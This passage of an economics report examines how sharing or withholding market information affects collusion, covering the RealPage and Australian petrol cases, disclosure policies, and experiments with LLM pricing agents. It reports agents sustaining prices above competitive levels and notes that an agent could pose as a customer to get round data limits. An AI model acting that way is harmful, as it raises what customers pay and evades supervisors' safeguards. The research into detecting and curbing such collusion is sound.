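When the sellers know demand exactly, the ceiling is 3,920. A monopoly price would earn 6,400 when demand is strong, so they have to cut the price to 30. The intermediary would choose the second column, where the sellers can't tell medium demand from strong. They therefore assume average demand of 140, charge 70 and expect to earn 4,900, which is exactly the new ceiling. The ceiling is higher because future profits are higher. The price no longer rises when demand goes from medium to strong, and with medium demand customers pay 70, more than the 60 a monopolist would charge. The sellers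 accept a slightly lower profit when demand is medium to avoid the price war when it is strong.

This is consistent with Kandori's theorem, which is about noise in what sellers learn about each other's past actions. Here the sellers see every price, and the intermediary hides demand instead.

An aggregation minimum doesn't prevent this either, because it hides individual contributors but not the state of the market. If anything, a larger group helps the intermediary, because the average rent of 20 landlords has half the ordinary variation of the average of five and is a better guide to demand. Sugaya and Wolitzky show that a more accurate intermediary leaves customers worse off whenever better information would lead a monopolist to set prices that are worse for them. Earlier work was more reassuring because it assumed that the intermediary would pass on everything it knew, including information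 that leads to price wars.

### The signal that is best for customers

Sugaya and Wolitzky also consider which information would be best for customers if the sellers still colluded as profitably as they could. With linear demand like that in the example, the best signal has two values and reveals only whether demand is above or below a cutoff. After the low signal, the sellers charge the monopoly price for the average demand below the cutoff. After the high signal, they know that demand is strong and have to start a price war.

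The third column of the table gives such a signal. With it, customers do slightly better than when the sellers know demand exactly, and almost twice as well as under the intermediary's choice. But the signals in the second and third columns both have two values, and differ only in whether they group medium demand with strong or with weak. A regulator who checked only that a report was coarse enough would approve both.

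The results depend on the product. Apartments differ in location and quality, so a landlord that undercuts its rivals wins only some of their tenants. Sugaya and Wolitzky find that for differentiated goods with linear demand, full disclosure is best for the firms. The profit they can safely earn then rises with demand at an increasing rate, without reaching a ceiling, so they earn more on average by setting the right price for each level of demand than by setting one price for several levels. When goods are identical and capacity is limited, the intermediary may want to hide either strong or weak demand.

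It is therefore uncertain how well the main model describes RealPage. Sugaya and Wolitzky argue that it fits fairly well, because RealPage knew more about demand than its clients did, and a 2024 study by Calder-Wang and Kim found that the clients' rents looked more like joint than individual profit maximisation. Sugaya and Wolitzky also see what they call limited evidence that prices respond to demand in downturns but are more rigid in upturns, as the model predicts. The complaint partly conflicts with this, since it quotes RealPage as saying that its software curbs landlords' instinct to lower rents dramatically when the market is down. Both could be true if rents fell in downturns but by less than they would have under competition.

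The model also leaves out landlords that don't use the software. RealPage's clients accounted for about 21 percent of multifamily rentals, although they had a majority in some local markets. A software company also may not want to maximise its clients' joint profit. Sugaya and Wolitzky cite the economist Joseph Harrington's argument that a company could sell more licences by maximising the difference between what clients and non-clients earn.

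### Who should choose the rule

The company that pools the data shouldn't choose how to group the data if its customers are the sellers. It has a reason to pick the grouping that raises their profits, and it could present this as protecting their privacy. A marketplace that takes a commission isn't neutral either, since it earns more when sellers' revenue rises. A regulator, a court or another body that doesn't depend on the sellers should choose the grouping.

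That body should fix the categories in advance and prevent the company from changing them with the market. When strong or weak demand tends to last, Sugaya and Wolitzky's intermediary reveals more after weak periods, because sellers who expect weak demand are less tempted to undercut. Reports that become less detailed whenever the market picks up are therefore a warning sign.

Figures about individual sellers also need separate rules from figures about demand. For figures about sellers, the regulator can require large groups, count agents under common control as one, and limit how often reports appear. Buyers can receive the same figures as the sellers. The proposed Agri Stats settlement would give US buyers most of the information the company collects from processors, which could help them negotiate.

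Information about demand is harder to regulate because the best rule depends on facts that a regulator may not know. In the example, the best signal leaves customers only about 4 percent better off than full disclosure, while a cutoff in the wrong place leaves them 45 percent worse off. If the products are nearly identical, a regulator who doesn't know where to put the cutoff should publish demand in full. Withholding it completely is worse for customers, but still better than letting the intermediary decide. If the products differ, as apartments do, colluding sellers may want full disclosure, so the regulator has more reason to keep pooled data out of live pricing, as the RealPage settlement does.

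## Withholding information from only some agents

Information may be withheld from only some sellers in a market, because a settlement binds one seller and not its rivals or because sellers pay for different data. Petrol prices in Melbourne rose after one retailer lost access to its rivals' prices. But prices fell when Keppo and colleagues prevented one of two LLM agents from seeing the other's past prices.

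### The Informed Sources case

Informed Sources, a data company, ran a platform on which Australia's five largest petrol retailers (BP, Caltex, Coles, Woolworths and 7-Eleven) shared the price at each of their stations every 15 or 30 minutes. Drivers couldn't see the data. The five retailers set prices at more than two thirds of the country's stations. In August 2014, the Australian Competition and Consumer Commission (ACCC) sued them and Informed Sources. It alleged that a retailer could use the platform to propose a price rise, watch whether the others followed, and withdraw the rise or punish them if they didn't.

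The case settled in December 2015. Coles agreed to leave the platform when its contract ran out in April 2016 and to stay off similar services for five years, while the other four could remain. Informed Sources also had to offer its data to outside companies, such as makers of price-comparison apps, but no app used it. The ACCC's chairman called Coles's departure "an extremely positive step towards increasing competition".

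The ACCC may not have expected Informed Sources to keep collecting Coles's prices after Coles's data stopped arriving. Informed Sources already employed people to drive around and note prices at stations outside the platform, and it sent them to Coles stations too. They recorded one price a day at about three quarters of Coles's stations, so the other four retailers could still follow Coles's prices, but Coles could no longer see theirs live.

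*Asymmetric Information Sharing in Oligopoly* (Byrne, de Roos and colleagues, 2023) measured the effect in Melbourne using daily prices from individual stations. Petrol prices there move in cycles. The retailers all raise prices sharply within a few days, then undercut each other daily until prices are close to the wholesale cost. After the settlement, the margin above wholesale cost, averaged over the stages of a cycle, rose by 5.9 cents a litre at Coles and 3.4 cents at the other four, or roughly 50 percent. Margins had previously fallen to about zero at the bottom of each cycle, but now Coles stopped cutting prices when its margin reached 5.5 cents, and its rivals stopped at 1.8 cents.

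These averages count every station and stage of the cycle equally, although drivers buy more petrol at cheap stations and on cheap days. The next table weights margins by estimated sales and compares the ten months before March 2016 with the ten months from May 2016.

| Retailer | Margin before (cents a litre) | Margin after | Change in profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coles | 7.8 | 11.8 | +4% |
| BP | 8.1 | 10.1 | +51% |
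| Caltex | 7.1 | 8.1 | +54% |
| Woolworths | 7.1 | 8.0 | +38% |
| 7-Eleven | 7.0 | 7.8 | +49% |
| Small chains and independents | 3.0 | 4.6 | +77% |

Coles raised its prices the most but lost about a third of its market share, so its profit hardly changed. Its rivals also raised their prices but gained customers. Altogether, the retailers earned about 33 million Australian dollars more a year, or 24 dollars for each household with a car.

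The margins are more certain than the profits, because Byrne and colleagues had the prices but had to estimate how much each station sold. They fitted a model of drivers' choices to a survey of 180 people in Melbourne in 2015 and 165 in 2017. The share who usually bought from Coles fell from 44 to 30 percent. Because the samples are small, the margin of error on that fall is about 10 percentage points, so it is uncertain how the gains were divided between Coles and its rivals.

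The study compares prices before and after Coles left the platform. It has no unaffected city for comparison because Coles left nationwide, and prices in Sydney changed in a similar way. Byrne and colleagues found no other major change in costs or ownership in Melbourne during the period, and the new pattern lasted through 2018. Coles's prices moved away from its rivals' in March 2016, a month before its contract ended, perhaps because it had already lost access to the data. Two of the researchers had worked for the ACCC on the case, and a third had worked for 7-Eleven.

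The study appeared in the Journal of Political Economy as Byrne, de Roos and colleagues (2025), with the same conclusion. The University of Liverpool's summary of the article, *The unwelcome effects of limiting price information sharing among oligopoly rivals* (2026), repeats the margin and profit figures given here.

### Strategic ignorance

Byrne and colleagues attribute the price rise to strategic ignorance. A seller can gain from not seeing its rival's price if the rival knows that the seller doesn't see it, because the rival then expects the seller to keep its own price unchanged.

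In their simplest model, two petrol stations each pay 100 cents a litre for petrol and split sales equally when their prices match. For each cent that one charges above the other, it loses 6.25 percent of total sales to its rival. Each station then earns the most by pricing halfway between its rival's price and 108 cents. If both set their prices at the same time, they charge 108 cents, the competitive price.

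Suppose the first station can't see the second's price and sets its own for the whole day, while the second sees the first's price before setting its own. If the first charges 112, the second does best by charging 110.

| | Both set prices at once | Uninformed station sets its price first |
|---|---|---|
| Uninformed station's price | 108 | 112 |
| Informed station's price | 108 | 110 |
| Uninformed station's share of sales | 50% | 37.5% |
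| Uninformed station's profit per 100 litres sold in the market | $4.00 | $4.50 |
| Informed station's profit per 100 litres sold in the market | $4.00 | $6.25 |

A station finds it easier to keep its price at 112 when it cannot see and react to its rival's price. If it saw its rival at 110, it would want to cut to 109, the rival would reply with 108.5, and both prices would fall back towards 108.

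Prices rise above the competitive level even though neither station threatens the other and each maximises its own profit given what it can see. In this model, profits rise by 12.5 percent for the uninformed seller and 56 percent for the informed one, whatever the costs. The estimated increases in Melbourne follow the same pattern, at 4 percent for Coles and 38 to 54 percent for the four retailers still on the platform.

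Coles's behaviour also fits. In the first tenth of a price cycle, its stations changed their prices 1.7 times on average before it left the platform and 0.5 times afterwards. Its rivals changed theirs as often as before.

Even if leaving the platform is profitable, each retailer would rather have another retailer leave, which may explain why none had left earlier. In the example, the station that stays informed gains $2.25, while the one that leaves gains only 50 cents.

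### Why removing one retailer failed, and what removing two might do

The ACCC had hoped the settlement would also disrupt the sharp price rises that start each cycle. Leading a rise is risky because the first retailer to raise its prices loses customers until the others follow. Usually a few stations raise their prices early, showing which price to aim for. A retailer then has to be the first to raise prices across its whole network.

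*Price Coordination with Asymmetric Information Sharing* (Byrne, de Roos and colleagues, 2024) models a retailer's decision about whether to raise its prices. Suppose each retailer earns 20 a day while all prices are low and 60 once all are high. While only some retailers have raised their prices, each of those earns 5 a day and each of the others earns 50.

If all five retailers can see each other's prices, they raise them almost together. The last retailer with low prices raises them at the next report, because 60 is more than 50. When two still have low prices, each knows the other will follow if it raises its prices first, so neither waits long. The same reasoning applies with three, four or five. Byrne and colleagues call this a domino effect.

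Withholding information from one retailer doesn't stop retailers from raising prices one after another. The uninformed retailer can't wait to see what the others do, but it can raise its price first, knowing that they will see the rise and follow. The Melbourne data fit this prediction. The price rises took 5.57 days on average while Coles was on the platform and 5.60 days after it left. The share of Coles stations that raised prices the day before the overall market did rose from 19 to 41 percent, while the other retailers' timing didn't change significantly.

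When two retailers are uninformed, neither can see whether the other has raised its prices, so neither can set off a chain of increases alone. In a simplified calculation with the same numbers, a retailer that thinks the other is equally likely to raise its prices or wait would expect to earn (60 + 5)/2 = 32.5 by raising its own and (50 + 20)/2 = 35 by waiting. Both therefore wait, and prices stay low. But if a retailer that raised its prices alone earned 15 instead of 5, the average from raising prices would be 37.5, and both would do it.

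Byrne and colleagues reach the same conclusion with a criterion that favours the safer choice when players are unsure of each other. Removing two retailers stops the price rises only if raising prices first is costly enough, both retailers are large, and neither can easily get the other's prices elsewhere. Nobody has tried this remedy in a real market. Byrne and colleagues also model only the timing of price rises, and assume that the retailers will keep to the new price once they reach it.

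Strategic ignorance might still raise everyday prices when two of three retailers can't see their rivals' prices. Byrne and colleagues' 2023 paper includes a market of three sellers in which one or two uninformed sellers set their prices first. If the competitive margin is 8 cents, having one uninformed seller raises that seller's margin to 10 cents and the others' to 8.7. With two uninformed sellers, their margins are 8.9 cents and the informed seller's is 8.4. If none of the three can see the others' prices, they all set prices at the same time and the margin returns to 8 cents.

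### One LLM agent without its rival's prices

Keppo and colleagues' experiment had a different baseline, in which two fully informed agents kept prices 22 percent above the competitive level. In every round, each agent received up to 100 past rounds of its own prices, sales and profits, along with the other's prices. In the restricted version, one agent received only its own data. Both agents had instructions to maximise long-run profit with a discount factor of 0.95, and neither knew the demand formula. They set prices at the same time. A run ended once the two prices had stayed within 5 percent of each other for 100 rounds.

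The competitive price was 1.47 and the monopoly price was 1.92. Across ten runs, the average price was 1.80 when both agents were fully informed and 1.58, or 7 percent above the competitive price, when one wasn't.

Keppo and colleagues quote the reasons agents gave for their prices in one run. In round 2, the uninformed agent noted that it had no data on the other seller and chose "a cautious approach by keeping my price unchanged". It stayed at 1.60. The informed agent tested a higher price, 1.65, in round 7, but the other didn't follow. In round 41, the informed agent began testing 1.55. It later wrote that it could gain market share by slightly undercutting its opponent's steady price, and it settled at 1.55. Keppo and colleagues warn that such text doesn't reveal how the model reached its decisions.

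Keppo and colleagues interpret the result as a failure of monitoring, since an agent that can't see price cuts can't credibly threaten to punish them. But the outcome also resembles what happened in Melbourne, where the uninformed seller held its price steady and its rivals priced a little below it. We can apply strategic ignorance to Keppo and colleagues' market by letting the uninformed agent choose its most profitable price first and the other agent reply. Under the market's demand formula, the uninformed agent would charge about 1.64 and the other about 1.54. The average of these prices is 8 percent above the competitive price, close to the 7 percent in the experiment.

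So the two studies may not conflict. Making one seller uninformed may push prices towards a level somewhat above the competitive price but well below the fully collusive one. Prices would then fall if the sellers had been colluding successfully, and rise if they had been competing fairly hard. The close match could be a coincidence, though, because the uninformed agent chose 1.60 in the second round, before it could have learned much about the market.

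A check with GPT-5-mini, using five runs per condition, complicates this explanation. Two fully informed agents settled at an average price of 2.31, well above the monopoly price. When one agent couldn't see the other's past prices, the average fell to 2.09, which was still above the monopoly price and far above the level that strategic ignorance would predict. If both agents charged the average price, their profit gain would be about 0.14 with full information and 0.83 with the restriction. The restriction lowered prices and also increased the sellers' profits, because the fully informed agents had been charging more than the profit-maximizing price.

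### Teaching the other agent to charge more

An agent can also have better information about customers than its rival. Xu, Zhang and Zhao (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion and Price Discrimination*, simulate Q-learning agents selling to customers willing to pay different amounts. The better-informed agent learns a strategy called bait-and-restrained-exploit. It charges some customers a high price, which leaves those sales to its rival, and charges the others much less to win their business. It takes only a limited profit this way, so its rival still earns enough from high prices to keep charging them.

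The better-informed agent does better by leaving the less-informed agent some sales, so that it has no reason to cut its price. Suppose the less-informed agent has no costs, charges 8 and wins half of the customers, earning 4 per customer on average. If cutting its price to 5 would win it only 70 percent of them, it would earn 3.5, so it keeps charging 8. But if the better-informed agent took 80 percent of the customers, charging 8 would earn the less-informed agent only 1.6, and it would soon try lower prices.

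This advantage comes from customer data, so hiding rivals' past prices wouldn't directly remove it. A supervisor would have to limit the better-informed agent's customer data or give the other agent the same data.

### What could explain the difference

Besides the level of prices at the start, the petrol market and the LLM experiment differed in several ways that could matter.

| Difference | Melbourne | Two LLM agents | Evidence so far |
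|---|---|---|---|
| Speed of price changes | Coles changed prices less often than its rivals | Each set one price per round | Coles slowed down after leaving; Keppo and colleagues did not vary speed |
| Who moves first | Coles more often led the price rises | Both chose at once, but the uninformed agent held its price steady | Coles's shift fits the theory; Keppo and colleagues did not vary the order of moves |
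| Number of sellers | Five large retailers and a fringe of small ones | Two | Keppo and colleagues varied it only with fully informed agents |
| Reliance on retaliation | Possible, since rivals still saw Coles's prices | Difficult for the uninformed agent | Neither study tested it directly |

The Melbourne evidence can't separate these explanations, because Coles lost its data, slowed down and began to lead at about the same time. Byrne and colleagues cite a theoretical model by Brown and MacKay in which a difference in speed is enough to raise prices, and the seller that changes its price less often charges more and earns less than its faster rival. Coles also charged more than its rivals on the platform and its profit grew by less, although it still earned the most because it sold far more petrol.

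The number of sellers affects how much monitoring a restriction removes. When Coles left, the other four could still watch each other and, once a day, most Coles stations. With two sellers, hiding prices from one means only the other can monitor its rival. More sellers may also mean less collusion to disrupt. In Keppo and colleagues' experiments with fully informed agents, prices were 36 percent above the competitive level with three sellers, 11 percent with four and 3 percent with five. If five such agents were already pricing almost competitively, keeping one uninformed could lower prices only slightly and might raise them.

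Retaliation probably matters most, but the evidence on it is the thinnest. *Negotiating Coordination*, a study of hourly petrol prices, finds that retailers used recurring price wars partly as enforcement during a five-year change in how they set prices. Margins rose by 30 percent, and the change led to a federal antitrust case. This shows that petrol retailers can punish each other, but not that Melbourne's prices in 2015 depended on such punishment.

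Even where a cartel relies on punishment, slowing one member may do little. In Byrne and colleagues' market of three sellers, suppose the competitive margin is 8 cents and the cartel's is 16. If all three set prices at the same time, the cartel holds at a discount factor of 0.20 or more. If one has to set its price first, the threshold rises to 0.23, because the other two now earn more under competition, so a price war would hurt them less. The cartel can more than offset this by having the first seller charge one cent more than the others, which lowers the threshold to 0.19.

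That calculation assumes that every seller eventually sees a price cut. Coles probably did, since its staff could read the price boards of nearby stations. The uninformed LLM agent never saw its rival's price and could only guess it from its own sales. By Keppo and colleagues' formula, if the uninformed agent detected no price cuts, nothing would deter the informed agent from undercutting it, however patient the informed agent was. Slowing one seller down may therefore have a very different effect from leaving it with no information about its rivals' prices.

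A supervisor who can restrict only one seller should first find out whether the other sellers will learn its prices some other way, as Coles's rivals did. If so, and if the sellers already compete fairly hard, the restriction is more likely to raise prices than to lower them. Applying the same restriction to every seller avoids giving one of them a reputation for reacting slowly.

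## What markets lose when information is withheld

Restricting information for every seller also affects people who aren't colluding. Sellers use market data to decide how much to produce, and customers use it to compare offers. Companies thinking of entering a market use it to estimate what they could charge, and supervisors use it to look for collusion. ERCOT, which runs the Texas power grid, publishes every plant's hourly offers after 60 days. The users listed in *Your bids are showing* (Ravi, 2026) include economists measuring market power, researchers reconstructing supply curves and traders trying to predict shortages.

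### Sellers that know less about demand or costs

Even when sellers don't collude, the information they have affects what customers pay. Vives (1984), in *Duopoly information equilibrium*, analysed two competing sellers that each have some information about uncertain demand. They decide how much of that information to share, then choose either prices or quantities. If their products are substitutes, they share everything when they compete on price and nothing when they compete on quantity. Better information raises the sellers' profits in both cases, but for sellers and customers combined, it is beneficial when sellers compete on quantity and harmful when they compete on price.

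Suppose two sellers have no costs, and each sells a − 2 × its own price + the other's price units, where a is equally likely to be 90 (weak demand) or 150 (strong demand). Sellers that know a charge 30 when demand is weak and 50 when it is strong. Sellers that don't know it always charge 40. Customers prefer the constant price because they buy more when demand is strong, which is when informed sellers charge more.

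When sellers choose quantities and the price adjusts, sellers who don't know the level of demand each supply 72 units, which sell for 18 when demand is weak and 78 when it is strong. Sellers who do know it each supply 54 units at a price of 36 when demand is weak, and 90 units at a price of 60 when it is strong. Customers gain from the sellers' information because sellers supply more when customers want the product more.

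Uncertainty about a cost that both sellers share, such as the price of fuel, has different effects. Suppose a is always 120 and each unit costs either 0 or 30 to make. Sellers that set prices without knowing the cost always charge 50. If they know it, they charge 40 when the cost is 0 and 60 when it is 30, so customers buy more when production is cheap. The table shows how average profits and consumer surplus change when both sellers learn the uncertain number.

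| What is uncertain | What sellers choose | Change in joint profit | Change in consumer surplus | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demand | Prices | +400 | −500 | −100 |
| Demand | Quantities | +432 | +324 | +756 |
| Shared cost | Prices | +100 | +100 | +200 |
| Shared cost | Quantities | +108 | +81 | +189 |

Consumer surplus in the first row falls from 7,300 to 6,800. The signs in that row don't hold in every market. Vives finds that pooling demand information can be best overall when sellers compete on price and their products are close substitutes. The result for costs also depends on what each seller already knows. If each seller knows its own cost and the two costs are unrelated, learning the other's cost makes both sellers and customers in this price-setting market slightly worse off. Sellers may also learn too little even when nothing restricts their access to information. Jeitschko,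 Liu and Wang (2018) model sellers that invest in learning about costs before competing on price, and find that they acquire less information than would be best for industry profit or for welfare.

A platform whose agents set prices can therefore publish shared costs, such as wholesale prices, and hide each seller's own costs from the others. Deciding whether to reveal demand is harder. Hiding it may help customers if the sellers compete, but colluding sellers of nearly identical products can gain from not knowing how strong demand is. The supervisor has to know whether the sellers are colluding before deciding.

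### What Alberta's producers lost

Alberta's power producers said they needed the hourly report of rivals' offers to forecast prices. In *Wholesale Price Prediction*, Brown, Eckert and Silveira (2025) found that the report improved forecasts only under certain market conditions, and they judged the economic significance of the improvement to be minimal. Because the report also raised prices by an estimated 4 percent, ending it looks worthwhile, although producers may have had other uses for the data.

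Brown, Eckert and Silveira also point to other near-real-time information that could help producers predict prices. For example, an operator could report plant outages quickly and publish better forecasts of demand and wind without revealing what rivals are asking for their power. In their 2011 review, Baziliauskas and colleagues identified only a small subset of the Alberta operator's publications as a potential coordination risk.

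The effect on new companies is more disputed. Alberta's grid operator also buys operating reserves, capacity kept ready in case supply and demand get out of balance. Bidders in these auctions could see each other's offers, without names, as soon as they came in. The operator proposed switching to sealed bids and publishing individual offers after 60 days. The consultancy London Economics, in a report for the producer TransAlta, argued that this would not benefit new entrants. The operator asked two of the economists from the 2011 review, Baziliauskas and Yatchew, for their opinion. They replied in *Assessment of AESO Recommendations to Adopt a Sealed-Bid Auction for Operating Reserves* (2023) that auction research suggests sealed bids attract more entrants than open ones.

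They also noted that many small producers supported the change, while most larger ones preferred the open auction. Small producers have more in common with entrants, so their support is suggestive, but it doesn't measure entry. The loss of information would have been modest in any case, because most offers arrived near the end of the bidding window, which left little time to learn from them. The operator also planned to publish the total volume offered and the clearing price as soon as each auction closed.

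### What researchers and supervisors lose

Ravi measured how useful a grid operator's data remain when the operator protects individual plants. PJM, a grid operator in the eastern United States, waits four months and replaces each plant's name with a code that changes every year. Ravi disguised the Texas records in the same way and tried to identify the plants from public data on their capacity, output and operating hours. Of the 366 generating units from 2025 whose identity he could check, the method matched 25 percent to the right plant on its first guess and 45 percent within five guesses. A firm's pricing agent could run the same search. Exact totals also reveal information through subtraction, as average rents do.

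As an alternative, Ravi proposes monthly totals for each type of plant and price range, with normally distributed errors added. The resulting supply curve for the whole market stays within 11 percent of the true one, and the implied clearing price stays within $3 per MWh. Even an attacker who knows all the other units' offers can estimate only poorly what share of a unit's capacity is offered at a high price, with a correlation of 0.23 between estimates and true values.

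The mathematical guarantee is much weaker than this test result. Ravi sets ε at 10 for a unit's offers over a whole year, so removing that unit could change the probability of a published result by a factor of up to about 22,000. In the running example, the errors had to keep the corresponding factor for a single price cut below 2.25. A single cut changes monthly totals much less than removing a unit for a year does, but the guarantee alone doesn't establish that the noise would stop collusion.

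Researchers could still use such a release to study the overall market. But a monthly total, exact or noisy, doesn't show what happened at one plant or in one hour. It would have hidden the marked offers in Alberta, for example. Supervisors therefore need the original records, with names and times, even if nobody else receives them.

### Publishing concrete prices in Denmark

Several governments have published prices to strengthen competition. These policies show what customers may lose when a platform hides prices, and in which cases they lose nothing.

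Danish suppliers of ready-mixed concrete used to post similar list prices and give customers secret discounts, which averaged a quarter or more. In October 1993, Denmark's Competition Council decided to publish what customers paid, hoping builders would use the figures to find better deals. It collected invoices for two grades of concrete from 18 plants in three regions. About every three months, it published each plant's list price, its average price and the average of its five lowest prices.

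The result was the price rise of 15 to 20 percent that Huck and colleagues cite. Albaek, Møllgaard and Overgaard (1997), in *Government-Assisted Oligopoly Coordination?*, put the average increase between January and October 1994 at 19 percent, while consumer prices rose by 1.9 percent. They considered whether demand or costs could explain the increase. Construction was recovering from a recession, and concrete production grew by almost 20 percent in 1994. But plants had plenty of spare capacity, since they had produced over 50 percent more in 1987 while using only about 41 percent of their capacity. Cement had become cheaper, and wages and energy prices had barely changed.

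Differences within Denmark also suggest that publication mattered. Prices rose most and moved closer together around Aarhus, where the plants whose prices were published supplied nearly the whole city. The increase was much smaller around Copenhagen, where the Council published prices for only half of the plants. The size of the effect remains uncertain because no comparable market without publication was available as a control.

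The figures were typically three months old when published, about as old as the former US safety zone required. Sellers could apparently still use them, because each figure described one named plant. The Council stopped publishing them in 1996. It noted that actual prices had moved closer to list prices, but "solely by an increase in the actual price".

### Petrol in Chile and Germany, supermarkets in Israel

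In 2012, Chile required petrol stations to enter their prices on a government website and update them within 15 minutes of any change at the pump. The scheme started in the Santiago region in March and reached the whole country by July. In *Who Benefits from Information Disclosure?*, Luco (2018) used this staggered rollout to compare cities that had joined with cities that hadn't yet. Using data from six large cities between 2010 and 2013, he found that disclosure raised margins by 9 percent on average.

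The policy's effect on margins varied widely by area. Luco used smartphone app records of where people were when they looked up petrol prices. Margins rose most where few people searched, and rose least or even fell where many did. People searched more in richer areas, so the policy may have cost poorer drivers the most.

Germany started a similar scheme in September 2013. Stations must immediately report every price change to a central database, and app and website operators can use the data free of charge if they pass it on to consumers. In *Whom to Inform about Prices?*, Montag, Sagimuldina and Winter (2023) compared German prices with those in France, which didn't change its policy then, and found that disclosure lowered petrol prices by about 2.7 percent and diesel prices by about 1.8 percent. In an article for ProMarket, Montag puts the reductions at four to six cents a litre for petrol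 and two to four for diesel. Most of what drivers pay covers taxes and crude oil, and retail margins are only around 10 cents a litre.

Drivers reported the pre-scheme prices through an app, so the data may not represent all stations equally. Montag and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison with official weekly prices from other EU countries, which confirmed their findings. The effect shrank after the first five months and settled at between 1 and 2 percent. However, Forecourt Trader's *German Fuel Finder leads to "no clear reduction" in fuel costs* reports a claim, made at the trade magazine's own conference, that the scheme had not meaningfully changed average prices.

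Israel required supermarkets to publish their prices online. According to Luco's summary of a study by Ater and Rigbi, differences between stores' prices shrank quickly, and the general price level fell several months later. Montag and colleagues attribute the stronger competition to cheap chains, which used the published comparisons to make their advertising more credible. So shoppers could benefit without looking up prices themselves.

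### Why publication raised some prices and lowered others

To sustain collusion, sellers in the running example need a discount factor of at least 50/(50 + 40ρ), where ρ is the chance that a seller notices a price cut. Publishing prices raises ρ, but it can also increase the gain of 50 from undercutting, because more customers find the cheaper seller. If both double, the threshold stays the same. Publication therefore makes collusion harder only if it raises the gain by a larger factor than it raises the chance of detection.

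Suppose sellers used to notice half of all price cuts and now notice every one. If customers ignore the data, the threshold falls from 0.71 to 0.56, so collusion becomes easier. The gain from undercutting would have to double to 100 to bring the threshold back to 0.71. The undercutter would then earn 200, as much as both sellers together earn at the high price. But if sellers already notice nearly every cut, publication can hardly help them, and even a modest response from customers makes collusion harder.

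This fits the cases reasonably well.

| Case | What rivals learned | What customers did | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Danish concrete | Actual prices after secret discounts | Not measured | Prices up 19% in nine months |
| Chilean petrol | Every station's price within 15 minutes | Searched a lot in some areas and little in others | Margins up 9% on average |
| German petrol and diesel | Little that was new | Used a wide choice of apps and websites | Petrol down 2.7%, diesel down 1.8% |
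| Israeli supermarkets | Rivals' prices online | Saw comparisons in advertisements | Prices down after several months |

Before the new price data became available, Germany's large petrol companies already required their stations to collect nearby rivals' prices several times a day. Customers knew less, but within a year 44 websites and app developers were passing the new data on to them. Prices fell further when local radio stations began to report the lowest prices.

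The share of customers who compare prices can also matter when sellers don't collude. In Montag and colleagues' model, some customers compare all sellers and the rest pick one at random. If sellers have no costs and every customer is willing to pay up to 100, the model's formulas imply that customers pay 100 × (1 − the share who compare) on average. Suppose an app persuades a quarter of those who don't compare to start. If 20 percent compared before, 40 percent do now, and the average price falls from 80 to 60. If 60 percent compared before, 70 percent do now, and the average price falls only from 40 to 30. This could explain why petrol prices fell more than diesel prices. Diesel drivers in Germany travel about twice as far, so they had more reason to compare prices before the scheme began.

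How much customers use the information doesn't explain everything. Luco cites two studies of a South Korean scheme. One found slightly higher petrol markups where more people had smartphones, and the other found the opposite. *When Does Mandatory Price Disclosure Lower Prices?* (Montag, Sagimuldina and Winter, 2026) finds that disclosure works better where there are more sellers.

Sellers may also take years to learn to coordinate through published prices. Petrol stations in Perth, Australia, had to tell the authorities what they would charge the next day. According to research that Luco cites, they took twelve years to learn to use this system to coordinate effectively. A study of its first few years could have missed the danger. Pricing agents that practise in simulated markets might learn much faster.

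Margins can rise even when prices become easier to compare. Since April 2026, German petrol stations may raise prices only once a day, at noon, but can lower them at any time. ZEW's *Predictable Prices, Higher Margins?* (2026) compares the two weeks before and after the change. It finds that the rule made searching simpler but raised petrol margins by 5 to 6 cents a litre, with no significant effect on diesel margins. Because the rule also restricted when stations could raise prices, and took effect during an energy crisis, the study can't isolate the effect of better information.

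### Who should receive the detail

A platform can show a figure to some users and withhold it from others, since users of market data need different parts of it.

| User | Useful detail | What the platform can keep back |
|---|---|---|
| Customers | Each offer now available to them | Sellers' costs and sales; long price histories |
| Sellers | Market prices, shared costs, outages, their own results | Rivals' individual bids, discounts, costs and sales |
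| Possible entrants | Typical past prices and total volumes | Who charged or sold what |
| Supervisors | The full record, with names and times | Nothing |

Baziliauskas and Yatchew quote a similar recommendation by Holmberg and Newbery for electricity markets. Regulators would receive every firm's full offers, while the public would wait perhaps a year and might see only the offers near the market price. Publishing detailed current prices makes more sense in markets where customers choose between sellers themselves, as drivers and shoppers do.

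An AI agent can get around these limits by posing as a customer. After Coles left the Informed Sources platform, its rivals relied on people driving past its stations to check its prices, but an agent can check a website in seconds. Restricting who may use a data feed may not help much either, because a seller's agent could presumably get the data through a third party. ZEW's analysis used prices for every station in Germany from the country's database, obtained through a third-party platform.

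A platform can verify accounts and limit how many prices each can look up. But patient sellers may need to catch only about 7 percent of price cuts, as in the running example. An agent could catch that many by checking its rival's price in one randomly chosen period out of 14, and its requests would look like an ordinary customer's.

If any customer can see a price, the supervisor should assume that rivals' agents can see it too. Removing that price from a comparison site would then hurt customers more than sellers. The platform would do better to make such prices easy to compare and withhold information that an agent posing as a customer can't easily collect, such as rivals' sales, costs and losing bids.

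Negotiated prices are easier to protect. An agent posing as a builder could ask a Danish concrete supplier for a quote, but it would learn only what that supplier offered one new customer. To find out what other customers paid, it would have to see their invoices. The Competition Council published figures from those invoices to everyone, including the suppliers. It could instead have told builders the average discount in their region without naming plants. Suppliers might still have obtained that average from a builder, but they would not have learned from it which plant was giving the discounts.

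Customers may also use AI agents. If many let an agent compare every offer before each purchase, a seller who undercuts the others would win more business, and publishing prices would be more likely to lower them. None of the studies of these disclosure policies covers a market with such customers. A platform could test this by simulating markets where different shares of customers compare prices and the sellers' agents can learn from the published data.

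## What teams of AI agents lose when information is withheld

Hiding rivals' data can make a market less efficient, but agents that share a task may be unable to complete it without each other's information. A warehouse robot needs to know which aisle another robot is about to enter, and an agent that writes half of a program needs to know what inputs the other half takes.

### Late reports and wrong reports

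Suppose one agent can see whether a loading door is open or closed. In each step, the door stays as it is with probability 0.9 and changes with probability 0.1. A second agent can't see the door but has to choose an action that suits its current state. All it has is the first agent's report from d steps ago. The report is still right if the door has changed an even number of times since then, which happens with probability

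½ + ½ × 0.8ᵈ,

where 0.8 is the difference between 0.9 and 0.1. Guessing would be right half the time, so the second term is what the report adds. It shrinks by a fifth with each step of delay.

The platform could instead deliver each report immediately but reverse it with probability f. The second agent would then be right with probability 1 − f. The last column of the table gives the value of f that does as much damage as each delay.

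| Age of the report | Second agent is right | Equally damaging share of reversed reports |
|---|---|---|
| 1 step | 90% | 10% |
| 3 steps | 76% | 24% |
| 10 steps | 55% | 45% |

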